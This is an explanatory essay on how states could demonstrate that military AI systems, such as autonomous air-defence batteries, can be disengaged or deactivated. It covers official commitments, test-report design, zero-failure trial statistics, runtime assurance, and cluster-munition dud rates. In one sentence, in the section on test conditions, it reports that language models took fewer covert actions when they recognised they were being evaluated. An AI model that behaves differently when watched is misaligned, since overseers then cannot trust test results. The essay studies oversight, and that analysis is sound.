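# Proving to Allies, Legislators and Adversaries That Military AI Can Be Switched Off

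## What a state would have to prove, and to whom

Several governments have promised that people can switch off their military AI systems if the systems misbehave. Suppose a state runs air-defence missile batteries that detect incoming aircraft, classify them and fire without waiting for a person to approve each shot, because a person would often be too slow. The defence ministry announces that its officers can halt any battery within seconds. A member of the state's parliament, an officer from an allied air force and a diplomat from a hostile neighbour each ask how anyone outside the ministry would know. The ministry could offer test reports, combat results, a live demonstration or records logged by the batteries. How much this evidence would prove depends on exactly what the ministry has claimed.

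Official texts refer to both disengaging and deactivating a system. To disengage a system is to make it break off a particular engagement or task while it stays switched on. For example, the battery stops tracking an aircraft but keeps watching the sky. To deactivate a system is to switch it off once deployed, or to switch off its autonomous functions so that the battery fires only when a person fires it. A stop command is any order that does either of these things, whether a person sends it or a timer or sensor triggers it. During a raid, an officer who sees the battery lock on to an airliner wants to disengage it and keep the air cover, while an officer who no longer trusts anything on its screen wants it off. A state might manage one kind of stop well and the other badly, so a successful test of one is poor evidence about the other.

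### The promise as governments have worded it

The US Department of Defense made its version of the promise in February 2020, when it adopted five principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "governable" principle commits the department to building in "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" (*DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*).

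A few months earlier, an advisory panel, the Defense Innovation Board, had drafted a more specific principle. Its *DIB AI Principles supporting document* covered "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems showing "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The department's final text leaves open whether a person or a machine gives the order, and it omits the word "escalatory". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan attributed most of the differences to lawyers, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). That may well be the full explanation, but the omission of "escalatory" would matter more to a foreign government than to anyone in Washington, because escalation is the failure that government has most reason to fear.

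The board also said in a footnote that it had considered whether the department should build AI systems that it could disable completely. It decided not to ask for this because the military already owns ordinary weapons that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and a stricter standard for AI could constrain it. So the drafters do not seem to have meant that an officer could stop any system at any moment, and an outsider should not read the principle that way.

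The United States then promoted the idea abroad in a non-binding political declaration, launched in The Hague in February 2023. The early wording, which appears in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, followed the 2020 principle closely: states should design systems that they can disengage or deactivate. The final text, dated 9 November 2023 in the AGORA policy database's entry *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), is softer. Under measure J of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, states should have appropriate safeguards against failure, such as an ability to respond "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". Switching off is now only an example, so a government could endorse this text, fit a weapon with some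 other safeguard and no off switch, and still keep its commitment. Forty-seven states had endorsed the Declaration when Vergun reported on it for the Pentagon's news service in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*.

Neither text specifies how a state should show outsiders that the promise holds. Both provide for checks by insiders. Under the "traceable" principle, "relevant personnel" must understand the department's AI, with the help of auditable methods and documentation. Under measure F of the Declaration, each state makes its systems auditable by its own defence personnel. The nearest thing to a duty to outsiders is the endorsing states' undertaking to "release appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but the text does not specify what is appropriate, who should receive it or how often. Adopting the principles showed that the department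 was willing to announce a commitment, though Eric Schmidt, who chaired the advisory board, thought in 2020 that it demonstrated American commitment itself "to countries around the world". *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, allows that such announcements have some value as signals, but adds that they are unconvincing when a state's conduct plainly contradicts them.

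The American promise is still formally in place. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes the department's "Responsible AI" programme as the means of carrying out the 2020 principles. But it also says the department's January 2026 strategy redefined Responsible AI as using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The programme's working rules, six tenets from 2021, have little force. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

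Even a firm commitment would need its terms defined. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, a 2022 paper from a Georgetown University research centre, argued that engineers and programme managers need terms that do not combine several concepts, and proposed replacing "governable" with narrower words such as "safe" and "accuracy". The ministry's sentence about its batteries has the same problem.

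### Four claims inside one

A state that says it can switch a system off is claiming that a stop mechanism exists, that it works in time under stated conditions, that the fielded system is the same one that was tested, and that commanders would use the mechanism. Any of these claims can be false even when the others look sound.

The first claim is that a shutdown mechanism exists, and it may be true of only part of a system. Suppose the battery's console has a command that prevents further launches. The command works within a second, the software has not changed since the tests, and the officers practise with it every week. But the missiles have no receiver, so they cannot be stopped after launch. If no mechanism existed anywhere, the other three claims would be empty and the deception would be crude. A ministry is more likely to say that "the system" can be switched off when only part of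 it can.

Timing needs a clock, and "within seconds" does not say when the clock starts. Four delays add up:

time to stop = time to notice + time to decide + time to send the order + time for the battery to halt

Suppose an officer needs eight seconds to notice a wrong launch and decide to act, the order takes one second to arrive, and the battery takes one more to stop firing. In those ten seconds, a battery that fires every four seconds will launch two more missiles. A ministry that starts its clock when the officer presses the button can truthfully report a shutdown time of two seconds.

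The state would also have to specify the conditions under which it claims its result holds, such as range, jamming, loss of the radio link and the operator's workload. An outsider learns very little from even a genuine result if the ministry leaves these out. Loss of the link is especially difficult because, as CNAS pointed out, one reason for making a vehicle autonomous is to let it carry on without reliable contact with its controllers. Without contact, they cannot recall it, and only an automatic stop, such as a timer, would still work, if the designers built one. Climate and terrain matter too. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) warn in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, that a system good enough for deployment in a desert may not perform equally well in snow.

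The claim that the fielded system is the tested one can become false without anyone noticing. The battery passes its trials in spring. In summer the contractor updates the target-recognition software, and in the new version a stop order takes effect only after the current firing sequence has finished. The stop mechanism still exists, the spring result still holds for the version tested, and the officers are still willing to use the mechanism. The states behind the Declaration evidently anticipated something like this, since measure I calls for monitoring to make sure that updates have not degraded "critical safety features".

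The gap between test and field is probably widening. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that generative models change too often for a single round of testing to tell you much. They note that the January 2026 strategy requires the Pentagon to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release, and that it created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. Their argument concerns the kind of models that help to plan strikes, and the fire-control code of a missile battery may change far less often. But an outsider would need to find out how often it changes, and insiders do not always know what happens to a system after delivery. GAO surveyed ten officials working on ten military AI projects, and NPR reported that three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The sample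 is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but a foreign officer can hardly expect monitoring records from a project whose own staff do not know whether there will be any.

The last thing a state would have to prove is that a commander would actually switch the system off. Suppose the equipment works, the software is the right version, and during a raid an air-defence battery starts tracking what might be an airliner. The officer might leave the battery on for fear that the aircraft is a bomber, or might not think about it at all because the screen has been right all week. Persi Paoli and colleagues list this second habit, known as automation bias, among the unsolved problems of military AI. Pressure from above can have the same effect. CNAS describes how competition on speed could lead militaries to take people out of decisions even when they would rather not. Equipment trials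 do not test whether a commander would act, so the evidence would have to come from standing orders, training, and records of occasions when somebody did switch a system off.

### Who is asking

Legislators want assurance that the system they paid for has a working stop command and that the armed forces use the system within the rules legislators set. A Senate committee report requested GAO's review, and a Senate bill of June 2026 would make providing shutdown procedures a legal requirement. Legislators also need to know who runs a system, because otherwise they have no obvious witness to question about its off switch. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Pentagon's AI office, newly renamed the Super Intelligence Office, listed only two officials on its public website. Spokespersons would not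 confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, and others told Vincent that Congress needs to know who is accountable for such tools.

Allies want the system to be safe around their own forces. An allied pilot who has to cross the battery's sector cares whether it will stop in time if it mistakes her aircraft for an enemy's, under that day's jamming and workload and with the software version loaded on that battery. Whether the purchase was lawful matters little to her. Sometimes the ally will operate the system itself. Persi Paoli and colleagues expect security partners to share many models and much training data, and since performance does not transfer reliably from one setting to another, the receiving state may inherit a test result that does not apply where it plans to use the system.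 Allies do have channels for asking about testing. The Defense Innovation Board counted eleven countries with bilateral test and evaluation arrangements with the United States, as well as a programme that the United States set up from 2015 with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

Adversaries want to know that an accidental clash between fast automated systems can be stopped. They worry about a "flash war", in which two opposing systems react to each other in microseconds and the crisis grows before any commander can intervene. CNAS also warns that if an autonomous system fires on a country's troops, that country's leaders cannot easily tell an accident from a deliberate signal. It adds that a government that has agreed to a ceasefire may be unable to call back systems that are out of contact, so the shooting continues. Human armies have had the same problem. The Battle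 of New Orleans was fought after the treaty ending the War of 1812 had been signed, because news travelled slowly.

The adversary is in the worst position of the three audiences because it will see the least and because the evidence is thinnest for the part of the claim that matters most to it, the part about commanders. A stop command offers the adversary little reassurance if the officer holding it may not use it for fear of coming under fire as soon as the battery stops. The adversary also hears what officials say on other occasions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", a remark that NPR reported alongside GAO's findings. He was talking about the pace of development, but a cautious foreign general staff could understandably interpret the remark more broadly.

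If evidence about a stop command reassured an adversary, it would serve as a confidence-building measure. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* gives the standard UN definition: "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension", and to build trust between countries. Such measures stop short of arms control, in which states agree to give up certain weapons or certain uses of them. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, for example, set rules against dangerous manoeuvres between United States and Soviet warships and arranged regular consultations, but did not require either country to give up any ships.

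Confidence-building measures usually involve sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, agreeing on rules of the road or limiting military readiness. A state that invited a foreign officer to watch a battery respond to a stop command would be both sharing information and admitting an observer. Puscas found that governments with very different aims had all voiced support for confidence-building measures in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, but had not discussed in depth what such measures for AI would contain.

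## Test reports and the numbers behind them

Armed forces test weapons before fielding them, so the ministry with the air-defence batteries probably already has a report on its stop command. Suppose it publishes one sentence of the summary: "The stop command performed successfully in testing." That sentence would be true whether the crew had pressed the button three times on a quiet morning or three thousand times under heavy jamming.

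### What the report has to state

A count of successes means little until the report defines success. For the battery, a workable definition would be that no missile leaves its launcher more than ten seconds after the battery locks on to the wrong aircraft. The ten seconds are counted from the mistaken lock, not from when someone presses the button.

To time the whole sequence, testers have to make the battery misbehave without warning the crew. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends test interfaces that let testers alter sensor readings, inject software faults or override the control algorithms. It also recommends measuring how crews perform under stress, workload and fatigue. The department has separate rules for operational tests, in which ordinary military users operate a system in realistic conditions. Under *DoD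 Manual 5000.101* (2024), issued by the Pentagon's independent test office, operational testers evaluate how quickly an AI system responds to its user and whether the user can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. They also assess whether the system is "governable", as the 2020 principle defines it, though the manual leaves the specifics to a separate toolkit.

The test report should give separate results for disengaging and for deactivating the battery. For each, it should state the number of trials, the number of failures, the conditions and the exact software version.

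The reader also needs to know who ran the test. A contractor that wants to sell the battery knows its weak points and could design the trials to avoid them. Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers guard against one form of this by keeping a set of test data that the developers never see, so the developers cannot adjust the AI model to pass that particular test.

A useful pattern for the whole report comes from American missile ranges. A missile on a test flight may carry a flight termination system, which ends the flight if the missile heads somewhere dangerous, for example by cutting its thrust or breaking it up. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), a rulebook that the US ranges share, sets out what a test report on these systems must contain:

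- the results and the test conditions
- the serial number or other identification of each component tested
- any analysis that engineers carried out instead of a test
- all the performance measurements, for comparison with earlier and later tests
- every failure or anomaly, with the corrective action and the results of any extra tests

Measured stopping times show how close each pass came to the limit, which a list of passes does not. If the limit is ten seconds and the battery always stops within three, the crew has time to spare. If many of its stops take 9.8 seconds, a slightly slower radio link would turn passes into failures.

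With these details, the ministry could write a useful summary. It might say that ordinary crews who did not know when the fault would occur stopped the battery within ten seconds in each of 299 trials during March. It could add that the battery ran software version 4.2, that the army's test agency jammed the radio link in half the trials, and that the agency discarded eleven further trials for reasons listed in an annex.

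### How many trials are enough

The number 299 comes from a standard formula for a zero-failure test, a series of trials that supports a reliability figure only if every trial succeeds. In the formula, R is the reliability the ministry claims, meaning the probability that the stop command works on any one occasion. C is the confidence level, which sets how unlikely it must be for a battery less reliable than R to pass by luck, and n is the number of trials.

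Suppose the battery's true reliability is exactly R. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n succeed is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A battery with a lower reliability has an even smaller chance of a perfect run. The testers want to keep that chance of a lucky pass down to 1 − C, so they need:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since R is less than 1, ln(R) is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

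n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The number of trials is the smallest whole number that satisfies this condition. Jose (2023), writing for quality engineers, calls the result the success run theorem and states it as n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

At 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is ln(0.05), or about −2.996. For a claimed reliability of 90%, the bottom is ln(0.9), or about −0.1054. Dividing gives 28.4, so the ministry needs 29 trials. A claim of 99% requires 299 trials (298.1 rounded up), and a claim of 99.9% requires 2,995 (2,994.2 rounded up). As a rule of thumb, the number of trials is three divided by the failure rate, so cutting the failure rate tenfold requires ten times as many trials.

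The 95% confidence level for a perfect run of 29 means that a battery with a reliability of 90% or less would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the battery is at least 90% reliable, but a reader who had strong reasons to think the battery was bad could still reasonably suspect luck.

The formula can also be solved for reliability when a report gives only the number of trials. A perfect run of n trials supports a reliability of (1 − C) to the power 1/n at confidence C. At 95% confidence, ten successes in ten trials support a claim of only 74% reliability, and one success in a single trial supports a claim of 5%.

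The success rate needed depends on how often crews will use the command. If the armed forces send 100 stop orders during a war and each has a 99% chance of working, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. At 99.9%, it is still about 10%. Even one failure in a hundred may be far too many when an officer is trying to stop the battery from firing on an airliner.

### When one trial fails

If the battery ignores the stop order on trial 17 of 29, the test can't support a claim of 90% reliability at 95% confidence, even if the other 28 trials succeed. The documentation for reliability, a Python software library, likewise states beside its own calculation of 2,995 trials that a test with any failure does not reach the desired bound. Twenty-eight successes in 29 trials would still support a claim of about 85% reliability at 95% confidence, or 90% at about 80% confidence.

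A ministry might be tempted to keep the 90% in its headline and quietly lower the confidence level. Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, advises against changing the confidence level after a failure, and the writer recalls a professor who called it evil. The legitimate course is to decide before the test how many failures the plan will allow. If it allows one, a weak battery can pass in two ways, with no failures or with exactly one, and the testers have to keep the combined chance down to 1 − C:

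Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C

Allowing for one failure makes the test more than half as long again.

| Reliability claimed, at 95% confidence | Trials if the plan allows no failures | Trials if the plan allows one failure | Claim that survives one failure in the shorter series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | about 85% |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | about 98.4% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | about 99.84% |

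The testers need to choose the plan before the trials begin. Suppose they plan for 29 trials, see one failure, and only then extend the series to 46, allowing that one failure. Under this practice, a battery that works exactly 90% of the time has about a 7% chance of passing instead of the stated 5%. Running several series and publishing the best one is much worse. If the testers run ten series of 29, the same battery has a 38% chance of producing at least one series without a failure. An outsider therefore needs a test plan dated before the trials and an account of every trial, including any that the testers discarded.

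If engineers repair the cause of a failure, the battery is now slightly different, and on a strict view the count starts again from zero. The Range Commanders Council is a little more lenient with hardware. A repaired component undergoes the test it failed again, and then the remaining ones. If the repair involved soldering or disassembly, it also undergoes any earlier tests needed to show that the repair did no other damage.

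The council requires engineers to freeze the test set-up after an anomaly and tell the range's safety office within a day. Under the standard timetable, they then have two weeks to describe the anomaly in writing and 30 days to analyse the failure. The missile may not fly until the safety office approves that analysis. An anomaly counts as a failure unless the office decides otherwise, and a cracked circuit board counts even if the component passes its final test. A foreign officer reading the ministry's report would want to know whether anyone outside the battery programme had similar authority.

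### How missile ranges support a figure of 99.9%

The Range Commanders Council requires a flight termination system to have a reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) contained the same figure for civil launches, in a rule since replaced. To demonstrate that reliability with full trials alone, a missile programme would have to destroy 2,995 missiles in flight without a failure, which no programme would do.

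The council instead treats the requirement as met if the programme complies with the rest of the standard, which means following its design rules, testing the components extensively, and testing the entire system before flight. The 99.9% is a prediction engineers make from evidence about the parts. Under the old civil rule, the analysis had to use a statistically valid model, account for the reliability of every component, and allow for the effects of storage, transport and handling.

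Redundancy, the central design rule, explains how so few trials can support such a high figure. The system must still work after any single failure, so designers generally install two of everything, with separate power sources, cables and connectors, and place the two sets as far apart as they can. Suppose each of two identical channels works 97% of the time, a figure that 99 perfect trials would support at 95% confidence. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both fail at once is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.0009. The pair therefore works 99.91% of the time, and the programme has reached 99.9% with 99 trials instead of 2,995.

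Nearly everything there depends on the channels failing independently. One broken wire is unlikely to disable two receivers on opposite sides of a missile, but if both run the same faulty program, they will fail together. An outsider should therefore be wary of a battery whose main and backup computers use the same AI model to recognise a stop order.

The component tests are harsher than real use, so a few severe tests can stand in for many mild ones. A valve that survives violent shaking, for example, will almost certainly survive gentle shaking. Every unit goes through acceptance tests before it flies. In qualification tests, engineers expose sample units to more heat, vibration and shock than they expect in flight, and they never fly those samples. For parts that work only once, such as explosive charges, they fire a random sample from each batch and reject the batch if one fails.

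The ministry could use much of this method for the simpler parts of its stop command, such as the button, the radio and the switch that cuts power to the launchers. The method suits the AI software less well. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, components such as machine-learning models may have no underlying physical model that consistently predicts their output, so they need comprehensive testing of the system as a whole. A model that handles forty aircraft in a storm might still misread four on a clear day, so testers can't assume that the harder test covers the easier one.

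A Bayesian test can also reduce the number of trials, but the reader has to trust the ministry. Engineers combine the trial results with a prior, an initial estimate of reliability based on what they already know. *Bayesian zero-failure reliability demonstration*, a Durham University thesis, examines how redundancy can reduce testing under this approach and how the choice of prior changes the number of trials. Someone who starts by treating every reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely needs 28 trials without a failure to become 95% sure that the battery is at least 90% reliable. An engineer who also counts past experience as equivalent to 20 successful trials needs only eight. That experience may be sound, but a hostile neighbour has no reason to accept it.

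The ranges also keep the power to stop a missile separate from its ownership. Their safety staff attend the tests, approve the design, and can insist on operating the termination consoles themselves during a launch. An autonomously piloted vehicle must have redundant ways of ending its flight, including a radio link dedicated to termination. A ministry that followed this model would send its stop command by a path that did not run through the AI.

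An outsider who hears that a system "meets the standard" should ask which version, because each programme agrees a tailored copy with the ranges, deleting requirements that do not apply and rewriting others. A range that took no part in the tailoring does not have to accept the result. Ranges can also waive requirements that a programme cannot meet. A foreign engineer would learn far more from the tailored copy and the waivers than from the certificate.

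### Conditions that the trials leave out

The zero-failure formula works only if the trials are independent and resemble the situations in which crews will use the command. Suppose testers run 30 trials a day for ten days, and the stop command fails only in a kind of weather that lasts all day. They have sampled only ten days' weather, so ten days without a failure support a figure of 74%, no matter how many trials they ran each day. Software can make this worse because many programs always give the same output for the same input, so 299 identical trials might provide no more evidence than one.

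According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, repeating a test under the same conditions reveals a little about a system's variability but does not adequately show how it performs under other conditions. The guidebook estimates that the combinations of weather, terrain, background clutter, threats and friendly forces that an autonomous system might meet could easily run into the billions or trillions. Testers therefore have to spread their trials across the conditions most likely to matter.

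But this leaves less evidence for each condition. If the ministry divides 299 trials evenly among ten conditions, a perfect result supports 99% for that mixture but only about 90% for any one condition. An allied pilot who expects to fly through heavy jamming cares about the 30 trials with heavy jamming, so the report should give results for each condition.

Computer simulation can fill some of the gaps, especially for events that are rare or too dangerous to stage. The Department of Defense's manual calls for it in such cases and requires test plans to distinguish real data from synthetic data. Readers should look for the same distinction in the results, because 2,900 simulated stops and 95 live ones do not support the same claim as 2,995 live ones. The value of the simulated stops as evidence depends on how well the simulation represents the battery, the crew and the radio link.

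The formula does not account for enemy action, because a competent enemy, unlike the weather, will try to strike when the stop command is weakest. If jamming always blocks the stop order but the testers never jammed the link, the ministry could report 2,995 successes out of 2,995 for a command that an enemy can disable at will. The manual requires tests to include attempts to deceive the AI or corrupt its data, but the Department of Defense's guidebook acknowledges that such tests rest on assumptions about the adversary that may be wrong. The hostile neighbour has a particular stake in this problem, because in an accidental clash its own jammers might prevent the battery's officers from calling a halt.

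Good results on a test range may also measure the wrong thing. In a report on testing military AI, CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. A crew that knows it is testing the stop command will be watching for a reason to use it. AI models can also react to being tested. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that language models took fewer covert actions when they recognised that they were being evaluated.

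### Changes after the test

After a software update, somebody has to show that the earlier test result still holds. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the Department of Defense's guidebook reproduces in part, requires testing after a change to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The Pentagon's independent test office can order extra tests for every new operating state and when the state transition matrix changes. Under the directive, a change to the matrix may also require a new operational test of the whole system.

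A state transition matrix lists the modes a weapon can be in and the moves it can make between them. The battery might have modes for watching, tracking, firing and safe, and a stop command moves it from tracking or firing to safe. The update described earlier removed the direct move from firing to safe, so a stop order took effect only once the current firing sequence had finished. The contractor might have described the change as a small improvement to target recognition, but an outsider who could compare the matrices from before and after the update would see the problem without knowing how the AI recognises targets.

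If the software changed every month, the ministry would have to run about ten trials a day to support a new claim of 99% for each version. It will more likely run regression tests, a smaller set of old tests that engineers repeat, often automatically, to check whether an update has broken anything. This is sensible, but the report should not apply the figure from the original 299 trials to a version that has passed only 20.

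The Department of Defense regards any test result as a snapshot for systems that could keep learning after delivery. Its guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces. The change might go unnoticed until the vehicle reaches brown terrain. The guidebook also warns that a learning component may forget its training for rare but very important situations. A stop order in combat would be one of those situations if the learning component had any part in carrying it out.

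The guidebook describes runtime assurance, a design that reduces this risk. A simpler, predictable program surrounds the AI, monitors what it does, and can force the system into a safe condition. If the stop command is part of that outer program, the contractor can update the AI and keep more of the old evidence, provided the connections between the two have not changed. The outer program still has to detect when the AI has gone wrong, and the department considers defining that boundary a significant challenge.

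The Pentagon's December 2024 manual on operational testing excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until suitable test methods mature. A version number in a test report also does not prove which software a particular battery in the field is running.

### The model practices of December 2024

Rival states have no agreed form for a test report, but in December 2024 a group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a list of 22 practices for testing military AI. The list came out of almost two years of unofficial talks and binds no government. According to the summary in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), the experts agreed that testing should continue throughout a system's life, that test conditions should match deployment as closely as possible, and that testers should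 examine the human crew along with the machine. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a text with much of the same wording, adds that real data may be scarce because militaries get few chances to collect it and adversaries try to stop them from doing so.

The summary does not mention a stop command. The closest it comes is a recommendation that testers examine "rollback/failsafe modes", especially in high-risk lethal autonomous weapons. Rollback means going back to an earlier state or version, and a system enters a failsafe mode when something breaks. A battery might have both and still give its officer no way to halt it when it has picked the wrong aircraft but seems to be working normally. Under a separate practice, test plans should identify possible catastrophic errors and how to prevent, detect and remedy them. A government could reasonably include a stop command in that part of the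 plan, but it could also choose another remedy.

Negotiators who speak different languages may have to accept vague wording to reach agreement. CNAS (2024) quotes retired general Jack Shanahan on discussions of autonomous weapons in which Americans and Chinese misunderstood each other until both sides wrote down their definitions. He recalled that the Chinese might write "platform" where Americans wrote "system". In a promise about stop commands, that difference could affect whether the promise covers the missile, the launcher or the whole battery.

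The experts ask states to publish aspects of their processes and approaches to testing, and to exchange lessons from developing and using military AI. They also say test plans should state how testers will communicate results to "all relevant stakeholders", which a ministry could easily read as excluding foreigners. The ministry could therefore follow the practices and publish a full account of its methods without ever disclosing how many times the battery failed to stop. The experts do suggest that governments consider common standards for investigating serious incidents, and which of the practices might later become politically or legally binding.

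## Field results compared with test claims: self-destructing mines and submunitions

The best available record of outsiders checking whether a weapon switches itself off covers landmines and submunitions, the small bombs that a cluster shell scatters over its target. Several governments promised that these weapons would destroy themselves if nothing else set them off, and quoted failure rates from tests. After wars in Kuwait and Lebanon, people outside those governments counted the weapons still lying on the ground.

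A self-destructing mine contains a timer that blows it up after a set period, such as four hours or 15 days. A self-deactivating mine stops working when an essential part, usually the battery, runs out. Both mechanisms disable the weapon without anyone giving an order. Designers often add self-deactivation as a backup because it only requires the battery to go flat, whereas self-destruction requires a working timer, detonator and explosive charge.

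### The treaty limits

The main international limits are in the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), known as Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its Technical Annex covers anti-personnel mines that guns or aircraft scatter from a distance. States must design and build them so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If 10% fail to self-destruct, 99% of those must have dead batteries by day 120 to meet the second limit.

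The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless they fence, mark and monitor the minefield. No such figures apply to scattered anti-vehicle mines, which states have to fit with a self-destruct or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

An outsider would struggle to check a state's claim against these limits. The limits cover only "activated" mines, so a mine that lands without arming itself does not count, although a farmer who finds it may not know it is unarmed. The annex does not specify a number of trials, a confidence level or a type of ground. A state could also postpone compliance for up to nine years for mines it had already made. States report to each other every year and promise to consult if problems arise, but the Protocol does not provide for inspectors.

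### The M85 bomblet in Lebanon

The M85 is an Israeli-designed bomblet that weighs about 300 grams. An artillery shell carries 49 of them and releases them several hundred metres above the ground. Each bomblet arms itself in the air, which starts a slow-burning fuse. The bomblet should explode on impact. If it does not, the fuse should set it off a few seconds later.

Manufacturers and several governments put the M85 submunition's failure rate below 1%, and British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed 0.74%. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared such claims with what Israeli shells left behind in southern Lebanon in 2006. King was a former British bomb-disposal officer, Dullum a Norwegian defence scientist, and Østern an adviser to a mine-clearance charity.

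To calculate a failure rate, the researchers needed to know how many bomblets had fallen on a site and how many had not exploded. Clearance teams searched for these duds on the surface and down to 20 centimetres, and the researchers added those that other teams had removed from known positions. Israel had not released the number of shells it fired, so the researchers inferred it from the empty casings, base sections and craters that the shells had left. They published a rate only for the three sites where this evidence was enough to determine the number of shells.

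| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | at most 4 | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together the three sites had 42 duds among 392 bomblets, or 10.7%. A 1% failure rate would have produced about four.

The researchers left out shells that hit the ground unopened or opened too low. Including three such shells at Bafliyah would have raised the rate there to 25%. But they heard about a site only if somebody had found duds on it, and they did not claim to have measured the average for all of Lebanon. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study while Norway was arguing that a planned ban should not exempt such weapons.

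These are fair reasons to doubt the exact figure, but they can't plausibly lower it to 1%. At a fourth site, a film showed about 20 duds in a square 50 metres across. At a 1% failure rate, Israel would have had to fire about 40 shells at that spot, and the ground showed no sign of such a bombardment.

### Why the tests looked better

In 2006 Norway's army fired 192 shells onto a flat gravel range and found 104 duds among 9,408 bomblets, a failure rate of 1.11%. The test was very large by the usual standards, but the hard ground set off nearly every bomblet on impact, so only 35 self-destruct mechanisms were actually tested. Of those, 26 (74%) worked. Without any self-destruct mechanisms, the failure rate would still have been only 1.38%.

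The trial of 9,408 bomblets therefore tested only 35 self-destruct mechanisms. The ministry with the missile batteries could mislead people in the same way if it reported thousands of exercises without a wrongful launch, but its crews had needed the stop command in only 35.

The backup also used the same detonator as the main fuze, and neither could work unless the bomblet had armed, so a dented fuze or a torn ribbon could disable both. About half the duds that King and colleagues examined in Lebanon had not fully armed. In the rest, both the main fuze and the backup had failed.

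The failure rate also depended on how the shell was fired. A stronger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster, which can damage the bomblets as they leave it. In the Norwegian test, 0.92% failed with the weaker charge and 1.47% with the stronger one, but the public heard only the average. Israel's longest guns can use an even stronger charge, though the researchers did not know which charge the crews had used.

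Soft ground, bad storage and mistakes by frightened crews also cause duds, but they probably explain little here. The ground was mostly hard, the weather was good, and nobody was firing back at the Israeli gunners. The researchers found many ways for an M85 to fail but didn't work out how much each contributed to the roughly tenfold gap. That should worry an outsider, because a ministry can't correct its test results for a cause it hasn't identified.

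Some of the gap was between the governments' claims and their own test results. The failure rate was 2.3% in a British test in 2005 and 2.04% in an earlier test of Norway's stock. Britain's defence ministry combined its 2.3% with 0.74% from acceptance trials and told a campaign group that the overall rate was 1.9%.

The manufacturer went further and quoted a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which left out every dud that had not armed. The equivalent figure in Lebanon was about 5%. Leaving out unarmed duds makes sense only if they are safe. Norwegian scientists expected to confirm that they were safe. They tumbled 93 unarmed M85 duds in cement mixers to simulate rough transport, and 18 exploded.

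### American mines in Kuwait

The United States made much stronger claims for its self-destructing mines. According to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), the Pentagon claimed 99.99% reliability for self-destruction and more than 99.999% for the electric-battery backup. It based these figures on proving-ground tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years that left no live mines. That many tests without a failure support a reliability claim of about 99.996% at 95% confidence, which is enough for the 99.99% figure but not for the 99.999% one.

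By 2020, officials were citing a six-in-a-million chance that an anti-personnel mine would still be active after its set period (The Washington Times, 2020). To support that figure by live testing alone, they would have needed about 500,000 trials without a failure.

American forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War of 1991. At the official failure rate of one in 10,000, about 12 would have remained. Conventional Munitions Systems, an American contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield, reported finding 1,977. GAO also pointed to a 1998 field manual in which the Army told its soldiers that 2% to 5% of American scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended, which is at least 200 times the official rate.

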